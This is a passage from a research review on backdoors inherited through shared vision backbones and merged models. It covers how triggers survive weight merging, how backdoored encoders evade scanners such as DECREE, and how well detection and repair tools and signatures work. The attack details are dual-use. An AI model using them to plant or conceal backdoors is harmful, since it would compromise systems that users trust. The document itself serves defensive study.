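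They conclude that an attacker should start with the larger, more complex task. The results only partly support this, because poisoning low-light enhancement first and segmentation second also carried the backdoor to the unseen task. But that model would have been easy to reject, because even without a trigger its segmentation score had fallen from 0.49 to 0.37 and its deraining score from 27.01 to 15.72.

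The evidence that the backdoor reaches unseen tasks is weak, because there was only one such task, it closely resembles segmentation, and poisoning segmentation alone had already reduced its score to 0.02. Poisoning two tasks increased the damage elsewhere. With segmentation poisoned first and deraining second, the trigger cut the share of pixels with roughly correct depth to 0.15. The "13×" degradation in the abstract comes from the same model, whose relative depth error was 1.17, compared with 0.08 for the original.

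### Fine-tuning the model on clean pictures

Abad and colleagues then took models with a single poisoned task and fine-tuned them for five epochs. The table shows the results when the user had the full clean training set for the task listed in the second column. Each loss is measured relative to the original model, by overlap score for segmentation and by PSNR for the other tasks.

| Poisoned task | Clean task used for fine-tuning | Loss with trigger, before | Loss with trigger, after |
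|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Segmentation | 89.80% | 73.47% |
| Low-light enhancement | Low-light enhancement | 42.32% | 38.92% |
| Deraining | Deraining | 55.94% | 30.47% |
| Deraining | Segmentation | 55.94% | 50.91% |
| Deraining | Low-light enhancement | 55.94% | 54.20% |

The first row shows the paper's headline result for fine-tuning, reported in the abstract as 73.46%. Abad and colleagues write that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the simpler tasks, but a remaining loss of 38.92% in low-light enhancement contradicts this. The clean set for that task has only 485 images, so five epochs are very little training.

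Fine-tuning on a different task hardly weakened the deraining backdoor, so users who don't know which task the attacker poisoned may gain little by retraining on another. Testing the wrong task could also mislead them. After fine-tuning on segmentation, the trigger lowered the depth score by only 11%, down from 41%, but it still lowered the single-object segmentation score by 89%.

Changing the example picture did not help either. Abad and colleagues tried 485 examples with the low-light backdoor, and PSNR stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5.

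### Merging models by adding their weights

A developer can also use model merging to obtain a model for several tasks without training it on all of them. Merging arithmetically combines the weights of networks that different people have fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. One contributor may be an attacker who does not control the merge or know who else is contributing.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, analyse such attacks using task vectors. A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights. In an invented network with three weights, one contributor fine-tunes for road signs and another for car models:

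| Model | Weights | Task vector (change from pretrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (2, 5, 1) | – |
| Road signs, honest | (4, 5, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Road signs, backdoored | (4, 5, 6) | (2, 0, 5) |
| Car models, honest | (2, 9, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

The difference between the backdoored and honest road-sign models is (0, 0, 5). Pawlak and colleagues call this difference the backdoor vector. In the simplest kind of merge, the developer adds up the contributors' task vectors, multiplies the sum by a factor below 1 and adds the result to the pretrained weights. With a factor of 0.2, merging the backdoored road-sign model with the car model gives

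(2, 5, 1) + 0.2 × [(2, 0, 5) + (0, 4, 0)] = (2.4, 5.8, 2)

The backdoor requires raising the third weight from 1 to 6, but merging raises it only to 2. If the trigger works only when that weight is above 4, it has no effect on the merged model.

The factor also shrinks the useful changes. However, a pretrained model such as CLIP can already recognise many ordinary classes, so the merged model starts with part of each useful skill but none of the attacker's arbitrary rule.

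### Why some triggers survive the merge

Merging does not scale down the pretrained weights, so a trigger that already affects the pretrained model depends much less on the attacker's contribution. Pawlak and colleagues call such patterns inherent triggers. An attacker finds them by computing a patch that makes the pretrained model misclassify images. The researchers compared this approach with an ordinary planted patch by merging one backdoored CLIP classifier with five clean ones.

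| Attacker's data | Other five models | ASR, planted trigger | ASR, inherent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | same task | 0.25% | 34.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | five different tasks | 2.04% | 99.92% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | same task | 0.40% | 96.95% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | five different tasks | 0.67% | 99.89% |

Planted triggers became less effective in all four merges. Inherent triggers still worked after merging, and on CIFAR-100 they worked much better when the other models had different tasks. This difference is less certain than it looks because the 34.94% rate varied widely between runs, and on the ImageNet classes the two rates were close.

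The invented network illustrates a possible reason for the difference. If all six contributors train on road signs, each moves the first weight by 2, and the merge moves it by 6 × 0.2 × 2 = 2.4, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning would. If only one does, the merge moves the weight by only 0.4. For the attacked task, the second merge stays much closer to the pretrained model and keeps more of that model's weaknesses. Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks, while Pawlak and colleagues measured about 0.56 between models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

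Planted triggers can survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors into one, keeping only the weights that all of them changed in the same direction. The combined change was strong enough to withstand the scaling, and the trigger had a 100% success rate in all four of these merges. When they merged ten models for the same task, the success rate was only 12.23% on CIFAR-100 and 29.45% on the ImageNet classes.

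### A false label in somebody else's task

In most of these merges, the attacker targets the task they contributed. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tested attacks on other contributors' tasks. In one example, the attacker contributes a classifier for everyday objects, and the trigger makes the merged model label a speed-limit sign "stop sign" in another contributor's road-sign task. The attacker needs the target class's name and a few pictures of it, but doesn't need to know the task's other classes.

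The attack is possible because all contributors use the same CLIP text encoder and leave it unchanged. The words "stop sign" therefore have the same features in every contributor's model, so the attacker has a fixed target to match the triggered pictures to. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report success rates above 90% for attacks on both the attacker's own task and other contributors' tasks. The merged model outputs the answer the attacker chose, which is stronger evidence of an effect across tasks than a drop in picture quality.

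It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the backdoored contribution. Zhang, Chi and colleagues say that the computed trigger fails by itself, whereas Pawlak and colleagues found that inherent triggers still worked when all the merged models came from honest contributors. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, by Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the attacker contributed a CIFAR-100 model and targeted a class in a car-recognition task. The trigger had an ASR of 98.42% in the merged model and 79.31% in the separate car model, which came from an honest contributor. The paper does not discuss this comparison, but most of the effect may come from a weakness in the pretrained model. Testing the same trigger on a merge of only honest contributors' models would measure the backdoor's share more directly.

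Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the trigger changed the model's answers in tasks the attacker had not targeted. The average rose from 55.58% in the separate models to 69.64% after merging. In another set of tasks, it rose from 32.29% to 88.09%. They interpret this as the backdoor leaking between tasks. But in the first set, merging also lowered average accuracy on clean images from 83.22% to 63.62%, and a less accurate model's answers may change more easily when any patch covers part of the image.

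A developer can try to remove a backdoor by subtracting the vector that represents it. Pawlak and colleagues made a backdoor vector with a plain white square as the trigger and subtracted it from merged models containing a different, unknown backdoor. In a merge of ten ImageNet classifiers, this lowered the ASR from 84.01% to 66.83% with almost no loss of accuracy. The partial success suggests that different backdoors change some of the same weights. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, subtraction lowered the ASR from 98.42% to 64.18% but also lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points.

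### Joint training on classification and detection

None of these experiments includes an object detector. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) suggested poisoning the data for one task in a multi-task model to see whether the backdoor could target another task. A search of arXiv found no study that poisons a model trained jointly on classification and detection and then fine-tunes it on a new task.

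Related studies cover only parts of how backdoors behave in models trained or merged for several vision tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier first and built the detector afterwards, so the backbone was never trained on both tasks together. Wang and colleagues put five triggers into one encoder, but fine-tuned a separate copy for each classification task. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) studies attacks on shared-backbone models that are already in use, and these attacks don't plant backdoors. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies backdoors planted in a multi-task model and reports that their spread depends on the task and the model component, but the model processes speech.

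Abad and colleagues used a model whose pretraining included outlining individual objects and locating points on the human body, but they did not test the backdoor on either task. Such tests could have provided closer evidence about object detection, because both tasks require finding things in a picture.

It is unclear from existing results how joint training would affect a backdoor. A detection head needs features tied to particular places, so training it alongside the classifier might concentrate the trigger's effect on the patch, which helped the banana-textured trigger work in a detector. But clean retraining weakened the backdoor in that experiment, so clean detection pictures might also weaken a backdoor while the model is still learning it from the attacker's data. Researchers could test which happens by poisoning only the classification labels and measuring false detections before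 and after fine-tuning on a new task, with a jointly trained clean model as the control.

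## Checking, repairing and sourcing shared weights

A user who downloads pretrained weights doesn't know whether they contain a backdoor, or what its trigger and target class would be. The user therefore can't measure how often the trigger works, as researchers who planted the backdoor can. Good accuracy on clean images is little reassurance, because most of the attacks preserved it. The user has to look for indirect signs, and the available signs depend on the stage of the work.

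| Stage | What the user can examine | What can hide a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded classifier | Features, and answers in the original classes | The attacker has removed the target class, as in the latent backdoor |
| Downloaded encoder | Features only | The backdoor stays dormant until fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Answers in the user's own classes | The user's task lacks the target class |
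| Fine-tuned detector | Boxes, labels and confidence scores | The trigger may affect only one region, or make objects vanish without naming any class |

### Reconstructing a trigger class by class

Most scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a tool from 2019 that several of these research groups used, does this for a classifier with the help of its class labels:

1. The scanner takes a set of clean images and picks one class, such as "speed limit".
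2. It creates a random pattern t and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel. A stamped image is x′ = (1 − m)x + mt.
3. It adjusts the pattern and the mask, but not the model's weights, until the model puts nearly every stamped image in the chosen class. At the same time, it keeps the mask as small as possible.
4. It repeats the search for every other class and compares the sizes of the masks.

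Almost any class has a pattern that will make a model predict it, because pasting a speed-limit sign over a whole picture will make even a clean model classify it as "speed limit". In a backdoored model, the target class should need a much smaller mask than the others, since a small trigger is enough to produce that prediction.

To decide what counts as much smaller, the scanner computes an anomaly index:

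index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the masks' sizes and their median size. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the masks for five classes cover 30%, 34%, 36%, 40% and 8% of the picture. The median is 34, the distances from it are 4, 0, 2, 6 and 26, and the median of those distances is 4. The last class has an index of 26 ÷ (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 4.4. Neural Cleanse treats a model as backdoored if a class with an unusually small mask has an index above 2.

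### When the user's task lacks the target class

Feng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the three classifiers they had built on one encoder, which was backdoored using a reference image of the digit one. They also ran ABS, a scanner that looks for neurons that can push images towards one class.

| User's task | Includes the digit one | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
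| House numbers | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German road signs | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

A user who scanned only one of the last two classifiers could pass the encoder on as tested to someone who needs to recognise digits.

The misses are a little surprising because the trigger gives almost all pictures the same features. A road-sign classifier should therefore put nearly all triggered pictures in one class, even if the attacker did not choose it, and a scanner might then find an unusually small pattern for that class. Feng and colleagues do not examine why this did not happen.

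Label-based scanning also had mixed results on the classifiers that Liu and colleagues later turned into detectors. They tried Neural Cleanse and AEVA, a method that needs only the model's predictions for many queries.

| ImageNet classifier | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | AEVA (flags above 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.638 | −0.651 |
| BadNets | 2.152 | 4.568 |
| Banana-textured trigger | 1.927 | −0.653 |

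Both tools flagged the backdoor that failed in the object detector and missed the textured one, which worked there. But Neural Cleanse came close to flagging the textured backdoor, whose score of 1.927 is nearer to the threshold than to the clean classifier's score. With only one model of each kind, the gap between 1.927 and 2.152 could be chance. AEVA gives stronger evidence that the attack can escape a scanner, because its scores for the clean classifier and the one with the textured backdoor are practically equal.

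Liu and colleagues ran both scans on the ImageNet classifier before building a detector on it. The results therefore apply to a user who scans the downloaded classifier, but they don't show what a scan of the finished detector would find.

### Reconstructing a trigger without labels

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan an encoder directly, since an encoder has no classes to check one by one. A typical backdoored encoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same features, so DECREE searches for any pattern that has this effect.

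It starts, like Neural Cleanse, from a random pattern and mask. It stamps them on a batch of varied pictures, runs the pictures through the encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Then it adjusts the pattern and mask to solve this problem:

make the mask as small as possible, while the average similarity stays above 0.99

A clean encoder gives different pictures distinct features, so only a large pattern placed on them can make those features similar, but a small patch is enough if the encoder is backdoored. DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern's mask covers less than a tenth of the picture, counting partly replaced pixels in proportion.

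The scan doesn't require knowing the user's task or the attacker's target, and it works without the pretraining images. In one test, the scanner used STL-10 images on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the masks still clearly separated clean from backdoored encoders. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas the label-based tools took minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier for them to examine.

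Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of which had backdoors. It found 330 of those and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean encoders. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose backdoor target was not an image but a set of sentences about the digit one. The sentences give the trigger several slightly different targets, so the triggered features cluster less tightly.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on backdoors that suited it. For attacks with an image as the target, they kept only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%, and their main tests used patch triggers. They report that DECREE can miss triggers that spread over the whole picture, as well as stealthier attacks.

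An attacker who knows about the scanner can also evade it. Feng and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder with an extra penalty for making its encodings of triggered pictures too similar. DECREE's mask grew to 14% of the picture, above the threshold, so the scan missed the backdoor. The ASR in the downstream classifier dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%, which would still be dangerous in most uses.

### Scanning a backdoor that is dormant

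Poison-then-Hide is difficult for these tools because its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the attacker suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger before publishing the encoder.

Jin and colleagues scanned five published ResNet-50 encoders, the five aerial-photograph classifiers fine-tuned from them, and ten clean models. DECREE flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned classifiers, but the target class was not among the five it ranked most suspicious. That detection may have been luck, and a user who investigated those five classes would have found nothing.

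The scanners may have found nothing in the published encoders because there was no active response to find. That cannot explain the misses after fine-tuning, when the trigger worked on 87.05% of pictures. Those misses are probably due to the trigger's shape. Both scanners search for a pattern with a small mask, but a faint change to every pixel needs a large mask, even if the change is hard to see.

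DeDe instead examines each incoming picture. It trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from the encoder's features, assuming that the rebuilt version of a triggered picture will look unlike the original. DeDe lowered the ASR in the ResNet-50 models to 17.68%, but it did so by rejecting most pictures, both triggered and clean, and kept only 21.19% of the clean ones.

Among the triggered pictures that passed the filter, 95.56% reached the target class. If the 17.68% figure includes rejected pictures as failed attacks, DeDe let through about 18.5% of triggered pictures (17.68 ÷ 95.56), almost the same share as of clean ones, so it barely separated the two.

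Liu and colleagues had more success with a filter called TeCo, which corrupts a picture in several ways, such as blur and noise, and records how severe each corruption must be before the predicted label changes. A trigger tends to survive some corruptions and not others, so these severities vary more than for a clean picture. On the ImageNet classifiers, TeCo's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.93 for BadNets and 0.76 for the textured trigger. TeCo relies on changes in a single label, so it does not apply to a detector, which outputs a list of boxes.

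### Pruning neurons that clean pictures do not use

Some defences try to repair a model when its trigger is unknown. Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that the neurons carrying a backdoor are barely active on clean pictures. The user runs clean pictures through the model, measures how active each channel of a layer is, and switches off the least active ones. Jin and colleagues removed the least active 20% of channels in the later convolutional layers.

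| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, never pruned | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| Pruned before the user's fine-tuning | 92.22% | 60.46% |
| Pruned after the user's fine-tuning | 61.69% | 20.13% |
| The same model after more clean fine-tuning | 92.38% | 47.63% |

In the third row the backdoor looks much weaker, but the classifier also lost about 31 points of accuracy. A user would retrain such a model on clean images before deploying it. Retraining restored the accuracy but also raised the ASR to 47.63%.

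Part of the low figure may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than to the backdoor specifically. If the backdoor shares features with the clean task, as Jin and colleagues propose, damaging those features weakens both normal predictions and the attack, and retraining restores both. There would also be few neurons that are inactive on clean images for pruning to remove, which may be why pruning does so little here.

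The final attack success rate was still about 39 points lower than without pruning, so the repair had a lasting effect. Results varied considerably between runs, with confidence intervals of roughly ±9 to ±15 points for the pruned models.

MARTINI reconstructs triggered images and retrains the model to give them their correct labels. In a test by Jin and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% and left the attack success rate at 99.85%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy and gave an attack success rate of 81.50%. Jin and colleagues describe the starting model as already fine-tuned, but its figures match those they report elsewhere for the poisoned encoder before the hiding stage. The test may therefore have used an earlier and stronger form of the backdoor than a user would receive.

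### Copying a clean encoder's behaviour

In distillation, one network learns to imitate another. MIMIC repairs a suspect encoder this way, training it to give the same features as a reference encoder on clean pictures. It also compares which parts of the picture the two networks respond to at several layers. Layers whose features carry more information about the final output count for more.

The reference ought to be clean. Jin and colleagues tried a clean encoder and, apparently for users who have none, a pruned one.

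| Model under repair | Reference | ASR after MIMIC | ASR after more clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published encoder | clean | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| Published encoder | pruned | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | clean | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | pruned | 2.89% | 25.06% |

Every repair looked nearly complete until the next round of training. The low figures for the published encoder mean little, because its backdoor was already dormant before MIMIC was applied. For that encoder, the useful comparison is between 19.93% after MIMIC and fine-tuning and 87.05% after fine-tuning alone. By that measure, MIMIC removed most of the backdoor's effect, but far from all of it.

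A clean reference worked much better than a pruned one, but a user who has a comparable encoder and good reason to trust it could usually build on that encoder and discard the suspect one. Distillation makes more sense when the suspect encoder has some ability that the clean one lacks, though it may then weaken that ability along with the backdoor.

### The tool that worked on CLIP

CLIP-Inspector (2026) succeeded where the broader tools failed. It reconstructs a trigger using images from outside the user's task, then uses the reconstruction to repair the model. It was designed for CLIP models that users adapt by training prompts, and Jin and colleagues had to modify it for full fine-tuning.

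The check flagged all five backdoored CLIP classifiers. After the repair, the true trigger had an attack success rate of 2.15%, about what a trigger with no effect would score on these images. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 95.07%.

The result shows that the attack can be detected, at least in CLIP. Jin and colleagues treat the tool as specific to CLIP, so it does not help someone with a ResNet-50 or DINOv2 backbone. They report no results for clean CLIP classifiers, so the modified tool's false alarm rate is unknown. They also do not report another round of clean fine-tuning after the repair, the step that exposed the weakness of pruning and MIMIC.

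When a user scans a model matters as much as which tool they use. Scanning the downloaded model can catch BadEncoder's patch before the user builds on it, but cannot detect a dormant backdoor. Scanning after fine-tuning tests the model that people will use, but only for the classes in that user's task. The model needs another scan after any later training, including training meant to repair it. Even then, a clean result means little if the scanner looks for patches and the attacker used a faint pattern.

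### Why these tools do not fit detectors

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) explain what goes wrong when a developer applies a classifier's defence to a detector. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that would make a model assign every picture to a given class, but a detector doesn't assign a class to the whole picture. A disappearance attack also has no target class for Neural Cleanse to find, because it makes the detector omit boxes.

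Repair is also harder. A detector's training error sums over hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, most of them on background, so the correction for one tampered object supplied by the defender is a small part of the total. Pruning is hard to apply to transformers because the usual methods remove channels from convolutional layers.

ODSCAN (2024), one of the scanners built specifically for object detectors, reconstructs triggers as Neural Cleanse does. It narrows the search by assuming that the trigger acts locally and turns objects of one particular class into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that break the second assumption, in which one trigger relabels every object in the image, hides them all or fills the image with false boxes.

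The scanner ODSCAN labeled every model clean in tests where half the models were clean, so its accuracy was 50%. On a wider set of detectors, including some backdoored with the regional attacks from *BadDet*, its average AUROC was 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. The developers of a competing scanner reported these figures. They used ODSCAN's published settings and also tried giving it more time to search.

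### Counting predictions before the duplicates go

The competing scanner, DistScan, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, counts the classes of a detector's candidate boxes instead of looking for a trigger. Most detectors first produce many overlapping candidates, then use non-maximum suppression (NMS) to keep the best box for each object and delete its near-duplicates. DistScan counts the classes before NMS.

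The reasoning is that a detector learns how common each class was in its training data, and its candidate detections on clean images follow roughly the same proportions. Poisoned training distorts these proportions. A detector that has learned to relabel objects as "person" will slightly favour "person" even when no trigger is present.

DistScan drops candidates with almost no confidence, counts the rest by class, converts the counts to shares and compares those with the shares in the training data. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q with average M, this is

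JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all classes. The result is 0 for identical shares and grows as they move apart. An invented detector with three classes shows the scale:

| | Person | Car | Bus | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Clean detector's candidates | 48% | 32% | 20% | 0.0004 |
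| Backdoored detector's candidates | 65% | 22% | 13% | 0.017 |

If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, DistScan flags the detector.

In the main test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC and COCO, a quarter of them clean. DistScan's accuracy averaged 96.99% and never fell below 91.67%. On the wider set, its average AUROC was 0.87.

The accuracy figure is biased upward because the researchers chose each scanner's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they were scoring. They also kept only backdoors strong enough to push the detector's mAP below 0.05 when the trigger was present.

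The method is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN it needs cropped pictures of single objects, and its accuracy dropped from 96.30% to 67.59% with full pictures from VOC. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 caused a similar drop on COCO, though not on VOC. A user with one detector to check, and no collection of known clean and backdoored ones, would have trouble noticing a wrong setting.

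All these detectors learned their backdoors from poisoned detection data. A backdoor inherited from a pretrained backbone might be harder for DistScan to detect. If the user freezes a poisoned backbone and trains a new head on clean pictures, the head learns the class proportions of those pictures, and nothing in its training favours the target class. DistScan could then find normal class proportions in a detector that still reports a banana where there is only a patch. This would be fairly easy to test, because a user who has trained the head already knows the class counts that DistScan requires.

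### Repairing a detector with artificial attacks

Dunnett and colleagues repair detectors by adversarial fine-tuning. The defender does not know the real trigger and so computes substitutes for it:

1. Pick one object in a clean training picture.
2. Compute a slight change to the pixels inside its box that makes the detector either mislabel the object or miss it, whichever is easier.
3. Train the detector to find and name the object correctly despite the change.
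4. Repeat with other objects and pictures.

A backdoor is an existing weakness in a detector, so the computed changes should tend to exploit it, and training the detector against those changes should weaken the backdoor. To keep background boxes from dominating the correction, the researchers add an error term that covers only the predictions matched to the chosen object. This term is low when the true class scores high and all other classes score low.

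The method was tested on two convolutional detectors and one transformer, with about 5% of the original clean training data, which was 500 images for VOC and 100 for MTSD, a set of street scenes with labelled traffic signs. The true detection rate below is the share of objects with the trigger that the detector still names correctly.

| | VOC, best older method | VOC, adversarial fine-tuning | MTSD, best older method | MTSD, adversarial fine-tuning |
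|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ASR | 94.5% | 16.3% | 65.3% | 3.7% |
| Median true detection rate | 15.6% | 67.6% | 42.7% | 86.1% |

One of the older methods, plain fine-tuning on the same clean images, evidently did little on VOC. Chan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also found detector backdoors hard to remove by fine-tuning. With only a quarter as many clean images, the new method still lowered the median ASR to 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on MTSD.

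The repair lowers the detector's clean mAP by up to about a tenth. It works better against misclassification backdoors, where the median ASR after repair was 12.6% on VOC and 1.4% on MTSD, than against disappearance backdoors, where it was 37.9% and 25.1%. On MTSD's street signs, the extra error term raised the ASR for disappearance backdoors from 13.8% to 25.1%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to accept that trade-off.

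The method's larger gap for inherited backdoors is that it does not cover object generation. It protects real objects, while a generation attack acts on background. Object generation survived the move from COCO to VOC better than the other attacks, and it was the goal of the banana-textured trigger. The backdoors in the main experiments also came from training the detectors themselves on poisoned data, so the results do not show how the repair would affect a backdoor inherited from a backbone.

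To repair a detector with an inherited backdoor, Liu and colleagues tried only retraining the backbone on clean images. This weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it.

### What checksums and signatures establish

Since scanning and repair are unreliable, it matters where the weights come from. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues recommend controlling the sources of published weights, checking that nobody has altered the files, and inspecting the weights themselves. They note that tools for reconstructing triggers work well against reusable patches but poorly against backdoors that arrive through a pretrained encoder.

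Checksums and digital signatures are cryptographic tools for detecting whether a file has been altered. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and with a secure method any change to the file changes the string. If the checksum the user computes matches the one the publisher lists, the two files are the same. A digital signature also ties the file to its publisher, who creates the signature with a secret key that only they should hold. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

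A checksum is only as trustworthy as the source that lists it. The copycat page that Liu and colleagues imagined for their large transformers could list a checksum that matches the altered file. A signature would reveal the imitation if the user checked it against the real publisher's key.

Neither tool says anything about how the publisher trained the weights.

| Route of attack | Would checking the publisher's signature help? |
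|---|---|
| Someone alters a trusted encoder and republishes it on a copycat page | Yes, if the user has the real publisher's key |
| Someone replaces the file on the genuine page | Yes, unless they also have the secret key |
| The publisher is the attacker | No, the signature is genuine |
| An honest publisher trains on poisoned pictures from the internet | No, the signature is genuine |
| The backdoor is in the network's code | Only if the signature covers the code and its publisher is honest |
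| Someone changes the weights in memory after loading | No, the file itself has not changed |

The fourth row covers CorruptEncoder and the banana-textured trigger in its original form. A validly signed download from a respected laboratory's official page could contain either one. The threat in the last row is more plausible than it sounds. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on computer memory in which flipping a single stored bit activates a backdoor in a model that behaved normally until then.

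To learn more, a user would need a record of the training data, the code and any earlier weights the publisher started from. A signature on this record shows who vouches for it, and an auditor with access to the data could check parts of it. Such an audit would probably find the conspicuous "banana" pictures in the ImageNet attack, but a few hundred thousand subtly poisoned pictures among hundreds of millions would be much harder to find.

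Such records also help in running DistScan, which requires the number of objects of each class in the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that many publishers document these counts even when they keep the images private.

### Whether anyone has found one in use

In every experiment on inherited backdoors, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, usually in copies of public models, rather than starting with a backdoored vision backbone found in real use. Feng and colleagues had to make most of the backdoored encoders they used to test their scanner because so few were publicly available, and those few also came from research.

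No backdoored backbone is known to be in circulation, but this is weak evidence that none is. A backdoor has no effect until an input contains its trigger, and even then a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Few users have a reason to scan their weights, and the scanners they would probably try first missed several of the attacks described above. The experiments show what an attacker could do with a shared backbone, but they don't estimate how often anyone has done it.
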